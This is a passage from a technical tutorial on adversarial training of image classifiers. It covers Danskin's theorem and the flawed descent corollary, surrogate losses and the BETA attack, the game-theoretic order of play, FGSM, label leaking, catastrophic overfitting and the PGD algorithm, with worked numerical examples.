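An ℓ1 penalty with λ = 0.3 would add 1.05 to the loss for any data. The adversarial term adds almost nothing for an image far on the correct side of the boundary and nearly 1.05 for one that is badly misclassified.

The adversarial objective and the ℓ1 penalty also respond differently to larger weights. When ε is lowered to 0.1, the classifier is robust on the image with margin 1. Multiplying all the weights by 10 leaves the robust radius unchanged but raises the reduced margin from 0.65 to 6.5, so the adversarial loss falls from 0.420 to 0.002. Under ordinary loss plus an ℓ1 penalty with λ = 0.1, the same change raises the total from 0.66 to 3.5. So the ℓ1 penalty still discourages large weights once the classifier is robust,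 while the adversarial objective no longer does.

Xu and colleagues proved an equivalence that does produce an ordinary penalty, because their attacker has a different budget. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) states it for a support vector machine, which minimizes λ‖w‖ plus the sum of the hinge losses, max(0, 1 − m), over the training points. The robust version drops the penalty and lets an attacker move the training points, as long as the sizes of all the moves, measured in the dual norm, add up to at most λ.

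The hinge loss rises by at most 1 for each unit of lost margin, so the attacker can add at most λ‖w‖ to the total loss. The attacker adds exactly that much by using the whole budget on one point with a margin below 1. If the classes are not linearly separable, every choice of weights leaves such a point, so the robust problem is equivalent to the penalized one. In adversarial training, each image has its own budget ε, so the added loss depends on how many images lie near the boundary or on the wrong side of it.

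### Updating the weights

Gradient descent on the min-max objective needs the gradient of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights. Changing the weights changes the loss at the current worst perturbation, and may also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem (1966), which covers functions defined by a maximum, implies that if there is only one worst perturbation δ*, the gradient of the adversarial loss equals the ordinary weight gradient at x + δ*, with δ* treated as a constant. The change in δ* can be ignored because δ* already maximizes the loss, so a tiny allowed shift in it does not increase the loss to first order.

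For each small batch of images, adversarial training holds the weights fixed and searches for the worst perturbation of every image. It then holds the perturbed images fixed, computes the weight gradient as in ordinary training, and updates the weights in the opposite direction.

We can confirm the theorem with the linear example. At ε = 0.3, the worst version of the image is (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), with a score of −0.05 and a probability of 0.4875 for the correct class. The weight gradient there is −(1 − 0.4875) × (0.2, 0.5, 0.1), or about (−0.103, −0.256, −0.051). Differentiating the closed formula for the adversarial loss gives the same numbers. The table compares two steps of size 1 from the same starting weights, one against this gradient and one from ordinary training. The bias stays at zero in both.

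| Weights | Score of unmodified image | ‖w‖₁ | ℓ∞ radius | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1.000 | 3.500 | 0.286 | 0.718 |
| After an ordinary step | 1.121 | 3.688 | 0.304 | 0.686 |
| After an adversarial step | 1.123 | 3.398 | 0.331 | 0.643 |

The ordinary and adversarial steps raise the score by about the same amount. The adversarial step shrinks the weights, whereas the ordinary step enlarges them, which lets an attacker change the score more with a perturbation of the same size.

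Real networks don't satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly. Most use ReLU units, which output max(0, z) and have a kink at z = 0, so the loss is not smooth everywhere. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land on a kink. The inner search also finds local maxima rather than the global one. They therefore apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, so that the weight update at least protects against an attacker confined to that region. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* warns that a poor inner solution can send the weight update in a misleading direction, and notes that practitioners usually stop the inner search early.

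### The error in the corollary

Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem, that even when several perturbations tie for the worst, a step against the gradient at any one of them lowers the adversarial loss, provided that this gradient isn't zero. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed that the corollary is false and that such a step can raise the adversarial loss no matter how small the learning rate is.

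Cevher's lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) gives a single-weight counterexample in which a gradient descent step at a maximizing perturbation increases the adversarial loss. The loss is θδ, where θ is the weight and the perturbation δ lies between −1 and 1. The attacker maximizes this by setting δ to the sign of θ, so the adversarial loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximizer. If the attacker picks δ = 1, the gradient with respect to θ is 1, and a gradient descent step of size 0.1 moves θ to −0.1. This raises the adversarial loss from 0 to 0.1.

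The mistake is in the last line of the proof. The general form of Danskin's theorem gives the slope of the adversarial loss as the weights move in a direction h. This slope is the largest value of h·∇L over all the tied perturbations, where ∇L is the weight gradient at each one. Mądry and colleagues set h equal to g, the gradient at the perturbation they had picked. Since g·g is positive, the largest value is positive too, so the loss rises along g. From this they wrongly concluded that the loss must fall along −g.

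That inference is valid for a smooth function, but a maximum of several functions can have a kink where it rises in both directions, as |θ| does at zero. The correct calculation sets h = −g. The chosen perturbation then contributes −g·g, which is negative, but another tied perturbation may contribute a positive number, and by the theorem the directional derivative is the largest of these values.

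In the one-weight example, θ = 0 is already the best weight, so no step could have lowered the adversarial loss. With two weights, the error can lead to a step that raises the adversarial loss even though another step would lower it. For example, if the loss is 1 + θ₂ + 3δθ₁, again with δ between −1 and 1, the adversarial loss is 1 + θ₂ + 3|θ₁|, which equals 1 at θ = (0, 0). The gradient there at δ = 1 is (3, 1), and a step of 0.1 against it leads to (−0.3, −0.1), where the adversarial loss is 1.8. Lowering only θ₂ by 0.1 would reduce the adversarial loss to 0.9.

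Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) to find this better step. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi collects several adversarial examples for each image and looks for the shortest weighted average of their gradients. In the example, the gradients at δ = 1 and δ = −1 are (3, 1) and (−3, 1), and their shortest weighted average is (0, 1). If the shortest average isn't zero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss at every perturbation in the collection, but it may not lower the loss at a tied perturbation that the search missed.

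Exact ties between maximizers may be rare in real networks, but a near-tie is enough for a gradient step to increase the adversarial loss. At θ = 0.01 in the one-weight example, δ = 1 is the only maximizer and the gradient is correct, yet a step of 0.1 crosses the kink and raises the adversarial loss from 0.01 to 0.09. *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* reports that searches from different starting points typically end at clearly different perturbations of the same image, with similar losses. Near-ties therefore seem common.

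The lack of guaranteed descent seems to do little harm in practice. Mądry and colleagues saw the adversarial loss on their training images fall steadily, and Cevher remarks in the lecture that the flaw does not seem to matter. In Latorre and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, DDi raised robustness faster early in training for networks with smooth units and no batch normalization (a layer that rescales a network's internal values using averages over the current batch). Standard training with PGD, the many-step attack, still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

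*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* reports a further problem with DDi, using a classifier of film reviews. Under a word-substitution attack, the DDi classifier kept an accuracy of 61%, against 20% for an ordinary one. But its probabilities were so extreme that they disrupted the attacker's search. Once the attacker rescaled the logits to correct for this, accuracy fell to 23%. The paper attributes the overconfidence to a step in DDi that scales every weight update to the same length. When trained with a longer inner search, the DDi classifier kept 31% after the correction, so part of the gain was genuine.

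### Does the attacker maximize the right quantity?

Robust accuracy counts errors, but the min-max objective uses cross-entropy as a surrogate loss because an error count has no useful gradient. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. When the classifier makes an error, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least ln 2. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The defender limits the error by lowering this bound, but the attacker can raise the bound without increasing the error.

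Suppose class 1 is correct and an attacker can bring about either of two outputs:

| Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Best wrong logit minus correct logit | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.916 | −0.288 | no |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.799 | 0.201 | yes |

An attacker who maximizes cross-entropy can miss a misclassified input by choosing a correctly classified one with a higher loss. With K classes, the prediction is certainly right if the correct class has a probability above 1/2 and certainly wrong if it has less than 1/K, but between these values it can be either. The two thresholds are equal when K = 2, so the problem needs at least three classes. The prediction can be right or wrong at losses from 0.69 to 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and from 0.69 to 6.91 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

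Robey and colleagues also show that the failure can happen in a complete classifier, even if the attacker solves the inner problem perfectly. Their classifier has two inputs and three classes, with logits (−x₂, −x₁, x₁). The input is (0, −1), the correct class is 1, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.8. The perturbation with the highest cross-entropy is (0, 0.8), which gives logits of (0.2, 0, 0) and a loss of about 0.97, but the classifier still answers class 1. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) has a lower loss, about 0.92, but its logits are roughly (0.43, −0.57, 0.57), so the classifier answers class 3. By the formula in the previous section, the robust radius here is 1/√2, about 0.71, which is less than the budget.

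Their remedy is to give the two players different goals. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ and the wrong class j that maximize

zⱼ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ),

the logit of the wrong class minus the logit of the correct one. A positive maximum means that an error exists and that the attacker has found it. If the maximum is negative, the ball contains no error. The defender then adjusts the weights to minimize cross-entropy at the perturbed image. This is a two-level problem, in which the solution of the attacker's problem enters the defender's. It is no longer a zero-sum game, a game in which whatever one side gains the other side loses.

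Their attack, BETA, runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. They tested it on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on the RobustBench leaderboard at a budget of 8/255. Its estimates of robust accuracy were only 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher than those of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, and it ran about five times as fast. An existing attack that also targets specific wrong classes matched or slightly outperformed BETA on all nine networks, so the results do not show a special advantage for the new formulation.

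The benefit for training is less clear. Robey and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the cross-entropy attack and another with BETA, using ten search steps per attack, and tested both with a stronger version of PGD. At their best points in training, the cross-entropy network had a robust accuracy of 44.4% and the BETA network had 44.3%. By the end of training, the figures were 42.6% and 44.1%, because the cross-entropy network had more robust overfitting, a late decline in robustness on test images. With twenty search steps, BETA gave 45.3% at both points. BETA also takes much more computation, since it needs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10 and would need 999 on ImageNet.

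The objective as Mądry and colleagues wrote it still gives a robustness guarantee, so Robey and colleagues go too far when they write that the use of a surrogate voids all guarantees on the robustness of trained classifiers. Cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is at least as large as the error at every perturbation, so its maximum over the ball is at least as large as the worst error. If the maximum cross-entropy is below ln 2, the network is therefore robust on that ball. If BETA's search is exact, the cross-entropy at its perturbation, divided by ln 2, is also an upper bound on the worst error, and it is at least as tight as the bound from the maximum. The objection is therefore stronger against using cross-entropy to find errors than against using it as a training objective.

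Cross-entropy also has an advantage in training when the attacker and defender share it as their loss. If the worst perturbation is unique, Danskin's theorem justifies treating it as a constant when computing the gradient for the weights. In the two-level version, the perturbation maximizes a different function, so its shift as the weights change can affect the defender's loss to first order. The BETA training algorithm ignores this shift, so its weight updates don't in general follow the true gradient of its objective.

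Theorists have disagreed about whether minimizing a surrogate also minimizes the worst-case error. According to Robey and colleagues, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) claimed that no convex surrogate has the property this requires for linear classifiers under attack, and Awasthi and colleagues (2021) challenged the claim.

### The order of play

In the min-max objective, the defender moves first and the attacker responds to the finished weights, as in the white-box setting. If the attacker had to commit to perturbations first, the defender could tailor the weights to them. Moving second is never a disadvantage, so the loss is at least as high when the attacker moves second as when the defender does.

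When the min-max and max-min values are equal and both players can attain them, the game has a saddle point, which is a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing only their own. Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem, but the formula doesn't guarantee that such a pair exists.

Even when a saddle point exists, the classifier and attacker may not reach it by taking turns. Suppose a feature averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, and the attacker can shift it by up to 0.2. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attacker shifts it enough to reverse the averages. Retrained on the shifted data, the classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then shifts the feature the other way, the weight turns positive again, and the cycle repeats. The saddle point is a weight of zero, together with a shift of 0.1 that makes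 the two classes look the same. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proved that alternating best responses can fail to converge even for a linear classifier on data that mix robust and non-robust features. The game it analyzed still has a single saddle point, where the classifier is robust.

For linearly separable data, Papailiopoulos and coauthors (2019) found that a classifier retrained to fit its data completely after every attack may need exponentially many rounds to reach a large margin. Polynomially many rounds are enough if the classifier takes only a gradient step after each attack, as in adversarial training of neural networks.

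Other games have no saddle point unless the players can randomize. Suppose a defender has only two classifiers, A and B. Both label an image correctly, but one allowed perturbation fools only A and another fools only B. Whichever player moves second, knowing the other's choice, always wins. If the defender instead flips a coin for every input, and the attacker knows the odds but not the outcome, either perturbation succeeds half the time. The attacker can guarantee the same success rate by choosing between the two perturbations with equal probability, so the order of play no longer matters.

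Pinot and colleagues (2020) proved that a version of the adversarial game has no saddle point when both sides are deterministic, and that under mild conditions, for any given deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better. Meunier and colleagues (2021) showed that when both sides may randomize, the game has the same value whichever side moves first. The protection from randomizing depends on keeping each random draw hidden from the attacker. In the coin-flip example, an attacker with ten independent attempts has only about a one in a thousand chance of failing them all.

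## The one-step attack: the fast gradient sign method

Adversarial training requires a new perturbation for every image in every batch. The optimization procedure that Szegedy and colleagues used to find adversarial examples was too slow for this. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a formula that requires only one gradient.

### Deriving the step

Let g be the input gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation, the loss is approximately linear:

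L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g·δ.

The attacker can't change L(x), so the task is to make g·δ as large as the budget allows. This is the linear classifier's problem again, with g in place of the weights and the aim of raising the total instead of lowering it. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the solution is

δ = ε · sign(g),

where sign replaces each positive entry by +1 and each negative entry by −1. The approximate loss rises by ε times the ℓ1 norm of g. A pixel with a tiny gradient moves as far as a pixel with a large one.

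Under an ℓ2 limit, the best perturbation points along the gradient, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, so each pixel changes in proportion to its gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, tested this version and several other one-step attacks, including a targeted one that takes a signed step to lower the loss for the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

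The linear classifier from the earlier sections has weights (2, −1, 0.5) and gives the image (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) a score of 1. With logistic loss, the input gradient is −0.269 × (2, −1, 0.5), and its signs are (−1, 1, −1). The table shows both versions of the attack at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | New input | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) | 1 | 0.313 |
| One ℓ∞ step | (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) | −0.05 | 0.718 |
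| One ℓ2 step | (0.238, 0.331, 0.335) | 0.313 | 0.549 |

The linear approximation underestimates the loss after the ℓ∞ step, giving 0.596, because the logistic loss curves upward. Both steps still reach the maximum loss within the budget, because the logistic loss is highest where the score is lowest. The ℓ2 step leaves the classification correct because the image's ℓ2 radius, 0.436, is larger than the budget.

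Goodfellow and colleagues tested the fast gradient sign method on a logistic regression classifier that told 3s from 7s in MNIST. For this kind of classifier, the method finds the exact worst-case perturbation. At ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### The linearity argument

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

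1. In high dimensions, many tiny changes that all push a linear score the same way add up to a large change.
2. Trained networks behave almost linearly near ordinary images.
3. Therefore a perturbation computed from a linear approximation should fool deep networks as well.

If a linear score has n weights with an average magnitude of m, FGSM can change it by εmn without moving any pixel by more than ε. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the change is about 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 image and 47 for an ImageNet image. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel. The typical shift would then be only about 0.02 for CIFAR-10 and 0.12 for ImageNet, if all the weights were the same size. This is why random noise is much less harmful than a crafted perturbation.

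To support the second premise, they pointed to how engineers build networks. ReLU units are linear on each side of zero, which makes them easy to train, and engineers tune networks of S-shaped units to stay mostly on the straight part of the curve.

FGSM worked on deep networks. At ε = 0.25, it caused an error rate of 89.4% on MNIST in a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. When the researchers varied ε along the FGSM direction, the logits changed almost linearly and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, contrary to Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that they are rare but densely scattered, like the rational numbers.

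Linearity could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since networks trained on the same task may all resemble the same linear classifier. When the maxout network and a plain linear softmax classifier both erred on an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a strongly nonlinear classifier, the figure was 54.3%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis does not explain all the errors.

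High dimension alone does not make a classifier vulnerable. Suppose we duplicate every pixel in an image and give each copy half the original weight. The number of pixels doubles, but the score, the ℓ1 norm of the weights and the ℓ∞ radius stay the same. The argument also requires the weights to line up much better with the attacker's perturbation than with the differences between real images of different classes.

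*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the premise of near-linearity more directly. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. The paper found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that a path in the FGSM direction crosses significantly more regions than a path in a random direction. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation, but that explanation needs only approximate linearity, and a path can cross many regions without much change in slope.

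In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) attacked Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, with one step toward the least likely class. On average, the step reached only 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found. The two attacks' perturbations had a cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A linear approximation can therefore be good enough to cause an error but still be a poor guide to the worst perturbation.

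Other explanations do not depend on linearity, including the geometric account by Salvatore and colleagues described in the first section. They found that the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to one class vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary along roughly 20.

### Training on one-step examples

FGSM made adversarial training fast enough to use routinely. Goodfellow and colleagues minimized the average of the loss on each image and the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the perturbation as the weights changed. The maxout network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made on the original network. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise.

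All these tests used one-step examples. Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet with one-step examples aimed at the least likely class, then tested it against both one-step and iterative attacks. The table gives accuracy at ε = 8/255. The iterative results come from a slightly earlier point in training.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
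| One step toward the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps toward the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Many steps away from the correct class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

Training almost closed the accuracy gap for the one-step attack but gave no useful protection against the iterative ones. Mądry and colleagues found an even sharper contrast on CIFAR-10, where a network trained on FGSM examples had 90.9% accuracy against FGSM at ε = 8/255 and 0.0% against PGD, the many-step attack. They noted that training against FGSM can be reasonable at smaller values of ε, where the loss is often close to linear throughout the ball.

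### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network on examples from ordinary FGSM, which computes the gradient using the correct label. This network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8/255, so the attack was making images easier to classify.

They called this label leaking. One step along the sign of the gradient changes the image in a simple, predictable way that depends on the correct label, so a network can learn to recognize the change and infer the label from it. By their definition, an image's label has leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial version made using the true label but misclassifies the version made without it. The effect disappeared when they used iterative attacks or attacks that did not use the true label, and they recommended against measuring robustness with FGSM.

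*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputes part of this explanation, because its experiments produced the same effect in networks trained on examples made without true labels. In these networks, the gradient at the FGSM image was unrelated or slightly opposed to the gradient at the original image. A step that should raise the loss according to the gradient at x can therefore end up lowering it.

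A loss with one adjustable pixel shows how this can happen. Let δ range from −1 to 1, in units of the budget, and let the loss be

L(δ) = 0.6 + 0.2δ − 0.7δ³.

At δ = 0 the slope of the loss is 0.2, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is only 0.1. The maximum loss is 1.1, at δ = −1. With two classes, the classifier is right at δ = 0, more confident in the correct class at δ = 1, and wrong at δ = −1.

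This image would add little to the loss when training on FGSM examples. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that training can therefore minimize the one-step objective in two ways. The network can become robust throughout the ball, or its loss can curve so sharply near each image that the one-step attack produces weak perturbations. They call the second outcome a degenerate minimum.

Their measurements suggest that Inception v3 had ended up there. After one-step training, a single step achieved 7% of the iterative attack's loss, down from 19%, and the cosine similarity between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The gradients were larger on average than in the ordinary network (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attacker. This is gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the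 adversarial examples.

### A random step first

If the misleading curvature is confined to a small area around x, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues proposed an attack called R+FGSM, which moves every pixel up or down by α at random and then spends the rest of the budget on a gradient step:

x′ = x + α · (random signs), then x′ + (ε − α) · sign(gradient at x′).

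In the one-pixel example, the slope is negative wherever δ is more than 0.31 from zero, so a starting point chosen uniformly between −1 and 1 gives the right direction 69% of the time.

On the Inception v3 network trained on one-step examples, the random step raised the error rate under the least-likely-class attack from 26.6% to 64.8% at ε = 16/256. An attack with two gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so a random direction was a more useful first step for the attacker than the gradient at the original image. The random step also helped against the ordinary Inception v3, raising its error rate from 69.6% to 80.0%, so the loss seems less smooth close to the data even without adversarial training.

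A small MNIST network trained on examples from the stronger one-step attack, R+FGSM, reached over 90% accuracy against that attack but only 18.0% against PGD. Tramèr and colleagues had more success training on perturbations made on other, fixed networks. The network in training cannot weaken these perturbations. Their method reduced Inception v3's error under the worst transfer attack they tried from 40.8% to 33.4%, but it did not protect the network against iterative white-box attacks.

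### Fast adversarial training

One-step adversarial training seemed not to work until Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, got it to work on CIFAR-10 with two changes. They drew the starting perturbation uniformly from the whole ℓ∞ ball, then took a step of 1.25ε and clipped any pixel change larger than ε. Each pass through the data takes about as much computation as two passes of ordinary training, because it computes one gradient for the perturbation and another for the weights.

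The table gives their results at ε = 8/255 against 50 steps of PGD from ten starting points. All the runs used the same techniques to shorten training, such as low-precision arithmetic.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from x | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
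| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| PGD with seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' own comparison, PGD training did 4.6 points better than one-step training with a random start and took almost six times as long. They describe the two methods as equal because one-step training matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but that figure came from a different network and a weaker test.

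As the early-stopping row suggests, a network trained with plain FGSM becomes fairly robust, then loses that robustness within a single pass through the training data. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and proposed a remedy. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reports that the remedy works only for certain step sizes, depends on the network's design, and often produces networks that mask their gradients.

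### Why robustness collapses

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a network trained on CIFAR-10 as it collapsed. Around the 23rd epoch, its accuracy against PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy against FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone monitoring only FGSM, the attack used in training, would have thought the network had improved.

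Wong and colleagues suggested that random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes each pixel by exactly ε, so its perturbations lie at the corners of the ℓ∞ cube. To test whether variety mattered, Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with PGD but moved every perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety did not explain the benefit of random starts.

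They argue that the random start helps by making perturbations smaller. With a step of 1.25ε, about 62% of the pixels reach the limit and the rest stop short of it. For an image with d values, the root-mean-square ℓ2 size of the perturbation is

√d · √(ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)),

where α is the step size. At α = 1.25ε this equals 0.89ε√d, or about 7/255 per pixel when ε is 8/255. A smaller perturbation stays where the linear approximation is more accurate. At α = 2ε the formula gives the full ε√d, and this is the step size at which Wong and colleagues' network collapsed.

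If perturbation size is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should do about as well as FGSM with a random start, and it did. With early stopping, a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM with a full step. Training with a random start also still fails at larger budgets. The random start raised the largest budget at which training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255.

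FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the input gradient is the same throughout the ball. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at x and the gradient at a random point in the ball:

cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η)), with η drawn uniformly from the ball.

Gradient alignment equals 1 for a loss that is linear in the ball and is near 0 when the gradients at different points in the ball are unrelated. It dropped sharply when the network's robustness collapsed during FGSM training. GradAlign, which adds a term to the training objective that rewards high alignment, prevented the collapse even at large values of epsilon. The collapse also occurred in a network with a single convolutional layer and a few filters, so it does not require a deep network.

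### Recent results on causes and cures

Researchers have since proposed many other remedies, often with different networks and training schedules. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty methods under the same conditions and tested them with AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The table shows some of their results, with the standard deviation over three runs for CIFAR-10.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Seconds on CIFAR-10 |
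|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62% | 1,996 |
| Random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42% | 1,902 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86% | 1,941 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37% | 5,612 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64% | 2,605 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41% | 2,937 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90% | 7,027 |

N-FGSM starts from noise that may exceed the budget, and it does about as well as GradAlign in a third of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of larger images, GradAlign took longer than PGD training (35,944 seconds against 28,573), although one-step methods are meant to be faster. LIET removes label information during training, and NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. NuAT is the best of the one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but the worst on CIFAR-100, so a method's success on one dataset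 is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. On CIFAR-10, this holds against PGD training without weight averaging, which reached 44.33%. With averaging, PGD training did slightly better than every one-step method on both CIFAR datasets, but LIET slightly outperformed it on Tiny-ImageNet, with 19.88% against 19.77%.

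Researchers have also proposed a growing number of explanations for the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsing network almost completely loses the features that several classes share, but this doesn't establish whether the loss causes the collapse or results from it. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network respond to a planted pattern. In this account, the one-step perturbation acts as a weak trigger that identifies the class, much as in label leaking. The paper proposes repairs borrowed from backdoor removal, such as fine-tuning the network or resetting part of its weights.

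Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every 100 batches during plain FGSM training. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of recent weights kept a PGD accuracy of 44–46% throughout.

Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from the averaged values to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along this line, but 69–77% of the robustness disappeared. If the training loss hardly changes in that direction, gradient descent barely pushes the weights back. The cosine between the training attack's perturbation and PGD's gave some warning by declining over the 200–300 batches before the collapse, but measurements taken once per pass through the data were too infrequent to show it.

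This suggested a simple fix, replacing the weights with their running average whenever accuracy against PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan added this rule to a one-step method that penalizes differences between clean and perturbed outputs. Without the rule, the method had collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. With it, none of four runs collapsed, and robust accuracy averaged 50.45%, almost equal to that of PGD training with averaged weights, in about half the training time. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.15%, slightly above PGD's 26.90%, but the rule was never triggered, so that result is due to the underlying method.

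The timing of the reset matters. In one run, a threshold of 8 points led to a final robust accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of 10 delayed the reset by one pass through the data, but by then the average had deteriorated too, and the run ended at 7.94%. The rule doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there as well. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The rule would have missed the failure of one run of the underlying method, which lost its robustness on test images while its PGD accuracy on held-out images stayed high.

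## The iterated attack: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps, whereas FGSM takes a single long step. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can follow a loss that curves inside the norm ball, as the loss of a network trained on FGSM examples does.

### The algorithm

For an image x with an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw every entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, then clip x + δ so that each pixel value lies between 0 and 1.
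2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α to each entry of δ where the gradient is positive and subtract α where it is negative. The number α is the step size.
4. Project δ, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Restart from a new random δ, as often as the computing budget permits.

Steps 2 to 4 make up the update

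δ ← P(δ + α · sign(∇L(x + δ))),

where P is the projection. The attack succeeds if any run reaches an input that the classifier gets wrong. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its ℓ2 norm, as in the ℓ2 version of FGSM.

PGD raises the loss, so "ascent" would describe it better than "descent". The name follows the optimization convention of stating problems as minimization. Raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative, and Mądry and colleagues describe the attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss.

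PGD grew out of the basic iterative method, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The method starts at the unmodified image, changes each pixel value by one brightness level per iteration and clips the result each time. With ε measured in brightness levels, it runs for ε + 4 or 1.25ε iterations, whichever is smaller, which is enough to reach the edge of the ball. A budget of 8 therefore gives 10 iterations. On ImageNet, FGSM halved the accuracy of Inception v3 at a budget of 2, but larger budgets did little further damage until about 32. The basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM at budgets below 48.

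Mądry and colleagues ran the same loop from random starting points. To train their networks, they used 40 steps of size 0.01 on MNIST and 7 steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10. They did not restart the attack within a batch, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up in training.

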